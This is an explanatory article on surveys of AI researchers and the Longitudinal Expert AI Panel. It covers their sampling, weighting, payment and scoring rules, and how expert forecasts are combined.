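# Expert panels and repeated surveys of AI researchers since 2024

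## Three ways to survey experts about the future of AI

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and what effects it may have. They ask AI researchers, and more recently economists, company staff and policy specialists, for dates, probabilities or opinions. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count 19 surveys on when machines would match or outdo people at nearly everything, the earliest from 1972. As far as they know, they were the first to ask the same respondents for a second forecast.

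Two projects now track expert opinion over time. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gives the same questionnaire to new respondents every few years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same experts about once a month. The two designs support different conclusions, even when the questions are similar.

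In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question one sample of people once, recording their opinions at that time. In a repeated cross-section, they ask the same questions of a new sample from the same group each time, so readers can compare the group's opinions across years. In a panel, or longitudinal survey, they question the same people repeatedly, and each round of questions is called a wave.

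Suppose half the researchers in a field always expect a milestone in 2040 and the other half always expect it in 2060. A pollster surveys ten of them and happens to get four from the early group and six from the late one, so the average answer is 2052. A year later she surveys ten others, seven from the early group and three from the late one, and the average is 2046. She could report that experts now expect the milestone six years sooner, although nobody has changed their mind.

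With samples of a thousand, this kind of luck mostly disappears. A larger sample doesn't help, though, if the mix of people changes for a systematic reason, such as newcomers to the field giving earlier dates or people who expect later dates no longer responding. Fresh samples can also miss real changes of opinion. If five researchers moved from 2040 to 2060 while five others moved the other way, the average would stay at 2050 and two fresh samples would show no change. A panel catches both cases because the pollster can compare each person's old and new answers. But panels lose members between waves, which is called attrition, and if those who leave think differently from those who stay, the average will again shift because the mix of people has changed.

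### The AI Impacts surveys up to 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran their survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They invited authors who had recently published at leading venues. The first two rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added four more venues. The survey received responses from 352 people in 2016, 738 in the summer of 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in October 2023 (15%).

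The best-known question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and the probability of HLMI by that year. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this year was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. The last two rounds were about fourteen months apart, and the estimate moved thirteen years earlier between them.

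Opinion in the field very probably shifted between the two rounds. Sampling luck is an unlikely explanation, because among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the difference between rounds was far larger than chance would normally produce (p = .0001). The longer list of venues does not explain it either, since 2023 respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues differed by only about a quarter of a year on HLMI. The makeup of the sample does matter. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But even if the sample had gone from including no such graduates to including only them, the 50% year would have moved by only about 11 years, assuming the gap between the groups stayed the same.

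Those data do not show how far individual researchers changed their minds. The forecast would move by thirteen years if every researcher had shortened theirs by that much. It could also move by roughly that much if a minority had shortened theirs by several decades and the rest had not changed, or if some of the change had come from new authors with earlier expectations. Grace and colleagues compare the two rounds in aggregate. They mention that many researchers had taken an earlier round, but the 738 respondents from 2022 could make up at most 27% of the 2023 sample.

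The only earlier attempt to follow individuals was in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. For these 49, the 50% year moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. Between the full 2016 sample and a fresh sample in 2019, it moved only two years, from 2058 to 2060. The 2016 figure is 2058 here and 2061 above because the two teams combined the answers by different formulas.

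Forty-nine people are too few to settle it, and the change was not statistically significant. The two groups also answered different questions. The 49 saw the 2016 wording again, which required machines to be better at every task, whereas the fresh sample saw an easier milestone, which required machines collectively to be better than the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so forecasts among the fresh respondents may also have drifted later, even though their date hardly moved.

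AI Impacts tried something similar three years later. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave returning participants the questions they had seen before. The published summary has no separate figures for the returning participants.

### Five weaknesses of earlier surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LEAP, lists five difficulties that surveys of this kind face. The list is useful, but it is the LEAP designers' own account of their rivals, and each difficulty corresponds to a feature they built into LEAP, so it needs checking against what the earlier teams did.

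A sampling frame is the list from which a survey picks people to invite. Most earlier surveys used lists of authors at AI conferences, which left out many of the economists, company staff and policy specialists whom officials also consult. The people who reply may also differ from those who do not, which is called nonresponse bias. Murphy and colleagues point to a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which specialists in theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's effects. They add that earlier teams often collected demographic data but did not use it to reweight the answers.

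To check for nonresponse bias in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of the traits they checked had no significant association with the answers about HLMI. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to its timing, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. These checks cover traits that an outsider can look up and one that respondents reported, so the two groups could still differ in outlook. LEAP also relies on volunteers and can correct only for observable differences.

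A one-time survey cannot track how views change. Repeated surveys can track changes across the group, and the AI Impacts series did detect a large shift. A panel also shows how each person's views change. LEAP was slow to use this advantage because its designers planned to return to earlier questions only from the second year, so the early waves worked mostly as separate surveys of the same respondents.

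The third difficulty is ambiguous questions. If a survey team does not set rules in advance for deciding how a question came out, known as resolution criteria, two forecasters with opposite views can both claim to have been right. AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, but nobody can directly observe what a laboratory could have done. LEAP attaches written criteria to its questions, but its designers still dropped one, on the use of AI in school lessons, because too many people had misread it.

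Even with firm criteria, the wording of a question can change experts' forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds close to HLMI, but its 50% year was 2116 instead of 2047. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates differ so much, and they treat such effects as evidence against reading any single date literally. The 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question is also larger than the celebrated thirteen-year shift between rounds. Wording affects the comparison between rounds less than it affects the dates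 themselves, because both rounds combined the same two forms.

Fourth, long-run forecasts cannot be checked in time to help a government that must decide something now. Earlier surveys typically asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. LEAP mixes distant questions with some that could be checked as early as the end of 2025, in the hope that people who do well on the near questions deserve more trust on the distant ones. Murphy and colleagues present this as something to investigate, which seems right because a person may be good at guessing next year's test scores and know little about the economy of 2040.

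The last difficulty is that forecasting takes effort and surveys rarely reward it. AI Impacts paid its 2023 respondents $50 each, whatever they answered, for a questionnaire that took an estimated 16 minutes. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. People may also use a survey to express what they hope or fear. LEAP therefore ties part of the reward to a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they truly believe. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study led by Ezra Karger, who is also a LEAP co-author, as evidence that such rules improve forecasts.

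The list omits the problems particular to panels. Panels can lose members over time, and they can be small. LEAP began with 339 experts, about an eighth of the number who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023. Taking part can also change how members forecast. LEAP's participants see how their forecasts compare with other people's, and as questions resolve they will see how their accuracy compares too. This may well make them better forecasters, but it may also make them less and less representative of their colleagues outside the panel. The designers concede that no survey can fully overcome the limitations they describe.

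### Superforecasters

Experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its course. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite research in which subject specialists predicted poorly. For this reason, LEAP also puts its questions to superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

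Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing a year among the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. The operator of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, chose the others from the site's top performers. Research on the tournament found that the best forecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not produce. LEAP includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

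Superforecasters and AI experts can disagree widely. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues summarise, Karger and colleagues asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, with a wide margin of error around the experts' figure (roughly 0.5% to 10%). Asking both groups the same questions, including some that can be checked within a year or two, is a way to learn which group forecasts AI more accurately. The superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions about world politics, which have many historical precedents, and it may not carry over to a technology with few.

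### The main projects since 2024

AI Impacts ran another survey round in December 2024. LEAP had completed three waves by November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives exact dates for the fourth. One-off surveys also continued. Murphy and colleagues discuss two whose results came out in 2025, one by McClain and colleagues at the Pew Research Center and one by O'Donovan and colleagues. Both included questions about the future, but neither collected forecasts that could later be marked right or wrong.

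| Project | Design | What respondents supply | In the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, latest round | Repeated cross-section | Years and probabilities | December 2024 |
| LEAP | Panel | Forecasts with resolution criteria, and written reasons | About monthly since June 2025; fourth wave 20 November to 20 December 2025 |
| Pew Research Center (McClain and colleagues) | Cross-sectional survey | Opinions, including on AI's impact over the next twenty years | Results published in 2025 |
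| O'Donovan and colleagues | Cross-sectional survey | Opinions | Results published in 2025 |

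## Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues sought the experts whom policymakers and business leaders would be most inclined to consult, not a random sample of everyone who works on AI. They looked in four groups: computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. No directory of such people exists, so the team built its own from citation databases, conference programmes, company records and think-tank websites. The rules for inclusion differ a good deal between groups.

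### The source lists

To find computer scientists, the team searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for AI papers published since 2012 and took the 200 most-cited authors. Because such a list favours people late in their careers, the team added 100 authors who had first published within the past twelve years, ranked by citations per year. It also took the lead authors from the papers that reviewers had rated most highly at NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, from 2021 onwards. The OpenAlex search included papers on topics as varied as language processing, earthquake warnings and mineral prospecting, so some of the most-cited authors may know little about large language models, the subject of many LEAP questions.

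The economists came mostly from RePEc, a similar database for economics. The team looked for the most-cited authors on AI and technological change, then added 57 leading authors from the wider literature on innovation and growth, having meant to add 50 but made a clerical error. It kept only people with at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 institution, which left 323. Another 60 came from the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists from across the discipline.

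To find company staff, the team chose 20 leading AI laboratories based on the performance of their models and the computing power used to train them, then looked up the core contributors to their latest models, which produced 209 names. It also randomly selected engineers and researchers from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril. It hoped to find 550 people at these companies but found 370, partly because Crunchbase, the business database it used, had no contact details for ten of the 30 companies.

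To select policy researchers, the team listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within larger think tanks, and randomly chose five research staff from each, or fewer where it could not find five.

The team also recruited from two sources that were not limited to one group. The first was *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, which together name 173 people. The team invited those who fitted one of the four groups, and twelve of the 173 are on the panel. The second source was recommendations from people already invited. The team asked each of them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against filling the panel with one school of thought. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Anyone who joined this way had to qualify for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 citations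 (300 for students and postgraduate researchers), but only seven of those who enrolled did not meet this requirement.

### From 4,000 names to 339 experts

The original lists held 1,773 names and did not yield enough participants, so the team extended them to 4,013. It invited more senior computer scientists, and professors from the ten top-ranked departments. It added economists who had spoken at or attended events on the economics of AI, including some organised by OpenAI and the regional Federal Reserve banks. Among think tanks, it sent the most extra invitations to those with few replies. The industry list grew the most, from 561 names to 1,640.

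The table shows the number of participants from each group alongside the total on the full list. Each percentage is one published count divided by another.

| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
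| All four | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Policy researchers on the list were about three times as likely as industry employees to end up on the panel. The overall yield was 7%, compared with a 15% response rate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But LEAP asked people to complete a survey every month for at least three years, while the AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes.

These yields only approximate response rates, because Murphy and colleagues do not give the number of invitations sent to each group. They generally use "frame" and "invite pool" for the same people, and the team built the lists largely from people it could contact, so most people on the lists were probably invited. But policy researchers make up 21% of the initial frame by the counts above and only 16% of invitees according to a note in the paper's appendix. If some people never received an invitation, the response rate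 among those who did was higher than the yield in the table. The split between groups is also approximate. Murphy and colleagues say that they counted participants here by the list they came from, but the same note has identical proportions for respondents after the team had recategorized people by current employer.

The panel has 339 experts, counting everyone who gave complete forecasts in at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 industry staff and 119 policy researchers. This is 59 more than the table shows. People who joined through recommendations probably account for much of the difference, since they were on none of the original lists. A single wave can include fewer experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, because some members had skipped the wave or left.

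Superforecasters were far easier to recruit. The team invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., the company that maintains the list, and 60 took part. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had worked hard on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies. The team first invited about 2,600 of them, then sought Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school, because too few from either group had joined. The team weights the public's answers to match the US population on age, income, party and other traits, but people who volunteer for weeks of forecasting exercises may still follow the news more closely than other Americans.

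### Weighting the answers

Some kinds of expert joined much more readily than others. The team corrects for this with raking, a common polling method that adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches the frame on chosen traits.

Suppose half the people on a survey's list are academics and half work for companies, but the replies come from 75 academics and 25 company employees. The pollster can give each academic a weight of two-thirds and each company employee a weight of two, so that each group counts as 50 people. If the academics all expect a milestone in 2050 and the company employees all expect it in 2040, this weighting moves the average forecast from mid-2047 to 2045.

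To match a second trait as well, the pollster has to alternate between the two. Suppose half the people on the list are over 40, and the replies include 45 academics and 5 company employees of that age. After the first adjustment, for employer, the over-40s have only 40% of the total weight. The pollster raises their weights by a quarter and cuts everyone else's by a sixth, which corrects age but pushes the academics' share back up to 54%. She then corrects for employer again, then for age, and repeats this until both traits match the list closely enough.

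LEAP weights its experts' responses to match targets for seven traits: experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI laboratory, and ties to effective altruism. It also gives each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight. The targets come from the initial frame, so people the team added later count in the results but do not affect the targets.

The largest mismatch was in ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to wherever they will do the most good. People with such ties made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the frame, which makes them about 2.4 times as likely to be on the panel as everyone else. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes anyone whose employer has ever had funding ties to the movement and anyone whose work centres on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Some of the gap may also come from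 the later invitations. For example, the team invited staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, but left them out of the targets.

Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the sampling frame but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely as others to have joined. Those who joined and those who did not seem similar in seniority. Half of the respondents had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for all those invited.

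Weighting brought the first wave close to its targets. It lowered the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, slightly below the sampling frame's 14%, and raised the laboratories' share from 8% to 16%.

None of this reweighting changed the panel's main findings. For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures their spread. For experts, the typical difference was zero in all three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Medians are hard to move, however, because people tend to forecast in round numbers. If many experts answer 20%, the median can stay at 20% through quite large changes in the weights. Still, the result for effective altruism is reassuring. Cutting the weight of people in the movement by more than half made no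 meaningful difference, even though they seemed likely to skew the forecasts because many of them have thought hard about advanced AI.

Weighting cannot rule out that people's opinions affected whether they joined. If a laboratory has 100 employees on the list, half of whom expect rapid progress, ten from that half might join and only two from the other. Raking can weight these twelve people to match the laboratory's size, but ten of them will still forecast rapid progress. The method works only if people who joined hold similar views to people with the same measured traits who declined, and the team has no forecasts from those who declined.

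The low yield means this kind of error could be large. If 7% of the frame takes part and half of the participants hold some view, the share of the whole frame holding it could be anywhere from 3.5% to 96.5%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but only assumptions about the missing people can narrow the range. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their traits may miss some of the variation in opinion.

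Questioning the same people again doesn't reduce selection bias. If sceptics turned down the invitation in 2025, the panel will be short of sceptics in every wave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection bias among the limits of expert surveys and presents LEAP's repeated questioning as an attempt to address some of those limits.

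Raking also reproduces any imbalance in the frame. In LEAP's frame, 60% of people live in North America, 23% in Europe and 14% in Asia, and the weights pull the panel towards those proportions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates. Forecasts weighted to a frame with more experts from Asia might well be earlier too, although where people studied is not the same as where they live now.

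### Pay and funding

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. The team also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The panel had reached its ninth wave by June 2026, about a year after the launch, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

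At the median of 44 minutes a survey, the experts' fee comes to about $227 an hour. That is only a little higher than the roughly $188 an hour from AI Impacts' flat $50, and LEAP members do far more work in total. Superforecasters spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as experts, for half the money. The survey software stops timing whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up, so the real hours are longer and the real hourly rates lower. The fee is probably too small to matter much to a senior engineer at an AI company, which may be one reason so few joined.

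Very few experts rushed through the surveys. The team removed anyone who both averaged under 15 minutes a survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation, which excluded two experts and 35 members of the public. The team required both conditions because some members finish quickly by legitimately skipping questions on which they have inside information.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, fund the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $535,000 a year, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. If every wave had as many participants as the second, their fees would come to roughly $59,000 a wave, or $710,000 for a year of twelve waves, before any prizes or staff salaries. The expense of keeping several hundred senior people on a panel helps to explain why earlier teams preferred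 to survey more people once.

Critics could have reason to suspect a slant, because the panel's funder worries about AI risk and so many of the panellists work on it. The launch paper's authorship offers some protection. Eleven of its 23 authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Another eleven hold university posts, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik, both at Princeton, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, who co-led the project that identified the first superforecasters. The other author is Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The team has also published its selection rules in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

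### Who counts as an expert

Policy researchers are the largest group among the 339 experts, at 35%, while 76, or 22%, count as computer scientists. This may surprise readers who take "AI experts" to mean people who build or study AI systems.

The industry label understates the panel's technical knowledge, because the team sorts people by their current employer. A well-known computer scientist who now works at OpenAI belongs to the industry group. The 59% of industry members whose publication records the team could trace have a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 among the computer scientists. Industry members and computer scientists together make up 45% of the panel, and weighting the groups equally raises their share of the results to half.

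That equal weighting is a judgement about whose opinion should count. Economists get a quarter of the weight, which doesn't match their share of any actual population of AI experts, and giving them 10% would be just as defensible. The mixture suits some questions better than others. Economists and policy researchers may know as much as anyone about how quickly companies will adopt AI or how much electricity it will use, but their expertise is less obviously relevant to how a future model will score on a mathematics test.

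The bar for inclusion also varies. The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's members as people at the top of their fields. That description fits the most-cited authors and the members of the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, but it fits less well for engineers drawn at random from the staff of well-funded companies or researchers drawn at random from think tanks. Those people may be excellent forecasters, but they qualified because of their employers. Only ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

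The four groups have given nearly the same answers so far, which makes the panel's makeup matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The institute concludes that the groups do not differ systematically.

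The groups are small, however, so the comparisons could miss real differences. If about half of all experts agree with a statement, a standard test comparing two groups of 70 people would detect a difference four times out of five only if it were roughly 24 percentage points or more. The comparisons are therefore good evidence against a large difference between computer scientists and policy researchers, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

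## How the panel asks, scores and combines forecasts

Each LEAP wave has five or six questions, most of them on a single theme. The third wave covered AI adoption and its social effects. For one question, panelists forecast the share of US work hours in which people would have help from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, separately for the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030.

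### A question about working hours

Murphy and colleagues reproduce the text that panelists saw. It cited a June 2025 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which used a survey of 3,216 people to estimate that between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours involved generative AI.

The estimate is a range because respondents choose a bracket instead of reporting exact hours. According to FRED, the bank's online database, the brackets for how long they actively used generative AI on the days they used it are under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Someone who worked five eight-hour days and chose "1 to 4 hours" for each could have used it for 5 to 20 hours. The published figure is the midpoint, here 12.5 hours, or 31% of the working week. Many users fall into wide brackets. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*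 found that 47% of workers who had used the technology in the previous month spent between 15 and 59 minutes a day on it, and 32% spent an hour or more. LEAP's experts were therefore forecasting the midpoint of a rough self-report, and the true share of hours could be well above or below it.

Panelists also saw a historical baseline, which for this question was a single figure of 2.0% as of September 2024. The text described this as the average of the study's range, but the average of 1.3% and 5.4% is about 3.4%. The 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version has a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues use that midpoint when they report that the median expert expects more than a fourfold rise, to 18% in 2030. The rise is ninefold if measured from the 2.0% that panelists saw.

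The difference matters if panelists multiplied the baseline to get their forecasts. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% if the baseline had been 4.1%. An expert who thought directly about how much office work would involve AI by 2030 would have given the same answer with either baseline. Readers cannot tell from the forecasts alone which kind of reasoning was more common. A first-wave question on the number of jobs in different kinds of occupation had a similar error. It gave the 2024 total for a group of blue-collar jobs as 4,530,000 instead of 4,178,000. The wrong total implied growth of 11% in a year, although the text correctly gave the growth rate as 2.67%.

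For each date, panelists gave three numbers, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist who answers 10%, 18% and 28% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 10%, an even chance of it being below 18%, and a one-in-four chance of it being above 28%. Panelists could type the numbers or drag points on a chart, and could revise them for a short time after the wave opened. The software rejects impossible answers, such as a 25th percentile above the 50th, and the team corrects or removes any that get through in later edits. These checks affect fewer than 1% of forecasts.

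Panelists also explained their reasoning in writing. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words. A quarter of them were longer than 100 words, compared with nearly half of the superforecasters'. Human judges and language models decide which explanations win prizes, and the first wave had ten prizes of $200. The team keeps the marking criteria secret so that panelists cannot tailor their explanations to them.

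To settle the question, the team will use a later edition of the St. Louis study, taking the midpoint if the study gives a range. If there is no later edition, the team will use a similar survey, and if no survey is suitable, it will ask the panelists for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the current value. The team probably won't need a nowcast. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a tracker by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that collects the same measure every quarter. Once a result is in, the team scores the forecasts and awards prizes for accuracy.

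### Types of question

LEAP uses three types of forecasting question, each with its own scoring method.

| Type | Example | What the panelist gives | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040? | A probability for each date | Brier score |
| Quantile | What is the highest score an AI model will have achieved on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031? | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each date | Quantile score |
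| Point estimate | What share of LEAP's experts will say at the end of 2030 that shallow reasoning is still a serious limitation of AI? | One number | Squared error |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by July 2025. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve.

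Some waves also include open-ended questions, and the team uses the answers to write later questions. In the first wave, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The team sorted the replies into seven limitations, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what share of the experts would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. This is a sensible way to find out what experts think is important before asking them for numbers.

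The team settles questions with published data where possible and tries to anticipate problems in its written criteria. For FrontierMath, it relies on scores from Epoch AI, which developed the test. If Epoch changes the problems, the team will pay Epoch or another contractor to test the leading models on the original set. If that fails, at least three specialists from outside the panel will help to decide. When no data exist, the team can use nowcasts. It is also testing methods that don't require a known answer and reward people by comparing their answers with other participants'.

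A few questions will never have an answer. In the first wave, panelists gave probabilities for how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier developments, on a scale from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues regard this comparison as inherently subjective, so panelists could win prizes for their reasoning but not for accuracy.

### Why honest answers score best

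Suppose an expert believes there is a 60% chance that AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. She may be tempted to say 80%, to seem bold, or 50%, to seem careful. The Brier score penalises both. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the probability she reports, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she reports 60%, her score will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Given her own beliefs, she should expect

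0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If she reports 80%, her expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. If she reports 50%, it is 0.25. More generally, if her true belief is p, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term reflects how uncertain she is about the event, and she cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. The rule discourages large distortions much more strongly than small ones. For example, reporting 65% instead of 60% would add only 0.0025 to her expected score.

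The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* acknowledges that the score is hard to interpret on its own. On ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting, superforecasters led at the time with a score of 0.086, while the best AI systems scored 0.103. Few readers would know whether that gap is large. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Scales also differ between sites. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives 2 as the worst possible score, because the site adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this gives exactly twice LEAP's score.

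Quantile questions need a different rule, because each answer is a point on a scale and not a probability. The usual one charges different prices for guessing too high and too low. For a percentile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), a forecast q and an outcome y:

- If y is at or above q, the penalty is τ × (y − q).
- If y is below q, the penalty is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

For the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point of overestimation and 0.25 for each point of underestimation. If the panelist raises her answer by one point, her penalty rises by 0.75 when the outcome is lower and falls by 0.25 when it is higher. These effects balance when low outcomes are a third as likely as high ones, which means a one-in-four chance that the outcome is below her answer. That is the definition of the 25th percentile, so her expected penalty is again lowest when she reports her true estimate.

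Suppose an expert thinks the share of work hours in 2030 is equally likely to be 5%, 10%, 18%, 28% or 45%. Her true percentiles are 10%, 18% and 28%. The table shows the penalties she should expect for honest answers and for three ways of distorting them.

| Answers | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10, 18, 28 | 3.80 | 5.80 | 5.10 | 14.70 |
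| Five points lower: 5, 13, 23 | 4.05 | 6.30 | 5.85 | 16.20 |
| Five points higher: 15, 23, 33 | 4.55 | 6.30 | 5.35 | 16.20 |
| Falsely confident: 16, 18, 20 | 4.70 | 5.80 | 6.30 | 16.80 |

The last row has the worst average score, even though the panelist reports the central forecast she believes. Hiding her uncertainty hurts her score more, on average, than moving all her answers five points in the wrong direction.

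The panel scores point estimates by squared error, which the Brier score also uses. The best answer under this rule is the average of the outcomes a forecaster considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This average can be a number she does not expect to see, which mattered for one of LEAP's best-known results.

All these arguments assume that the reward rises steadily as the score improves. Suppose 100 panelists all believe an event is 60% likely and only the best score wins a prize. If 99 of them report 60%, the last can report 65% and beat them all whenever the event happens, which she would prefer to a tie with everyone else. A lottery would remove this incentive if equal improvements in score earned equal numbers of extra tickets. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, but they leave the full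 method of calculating prizes to a later update, so it is unclear how well LEAP avoids this problem.

The delay in paying for accuracy is another weakness. An expert who forecasts the work-hours figure for the end of 2030 cannot earn anything for accuracy until 2031 at the earliest, and the wait is a decade longer for the 2040 questions. For distant forecasts, the flat fee, professional pride and the prizes for reasoning probably motivate experts more than any scoring rule.

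### The median expert

The team usually combines the forecasts by taking the weighted median, the value with half of the experts' weight on either side. A few extreme answers hardly affect it. The median expert's forecast of 18% for work hours in 2030 is the median of the experts' 50th percentiles.

The team does the same for the other two percentiles, which gives 9% and 28%. It would be natural to conclude that a typical expert expects the share to fall between 9% and 28% with even odds. But "the median expert" is a different person for each number. Imagine a panel of three:

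- Ana answers 9%, 12% and 50%.
- Ben answers 5%, 18% and 20%.
- Chloe answers 15%, 25% and 28%.

The medians are 9% (Ana's answer), 18% (Ben's) and 28% (Chloe's). They match LEAP's medians, but no one on this panel gave all three. Murphy and colleagues warn against treating 9% to 28% as an ordinary confidence interval. But they also write in the same paper that the median expert gives a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%, which encourages readers to treat the range that way.

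The paper reports two other ranges for this question, and all three look alike.

| Range for 2030 | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 28% | The median 25th percentile and the median 75th percentile |
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the pooled distribution |

The 9% to 30% range measures only how much the experts' central forecasts differ. If every expert had given a central forecast of 18%, the range would shrink to a single point, however unsure they were. The pooled distribution reflects both this disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty.

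### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

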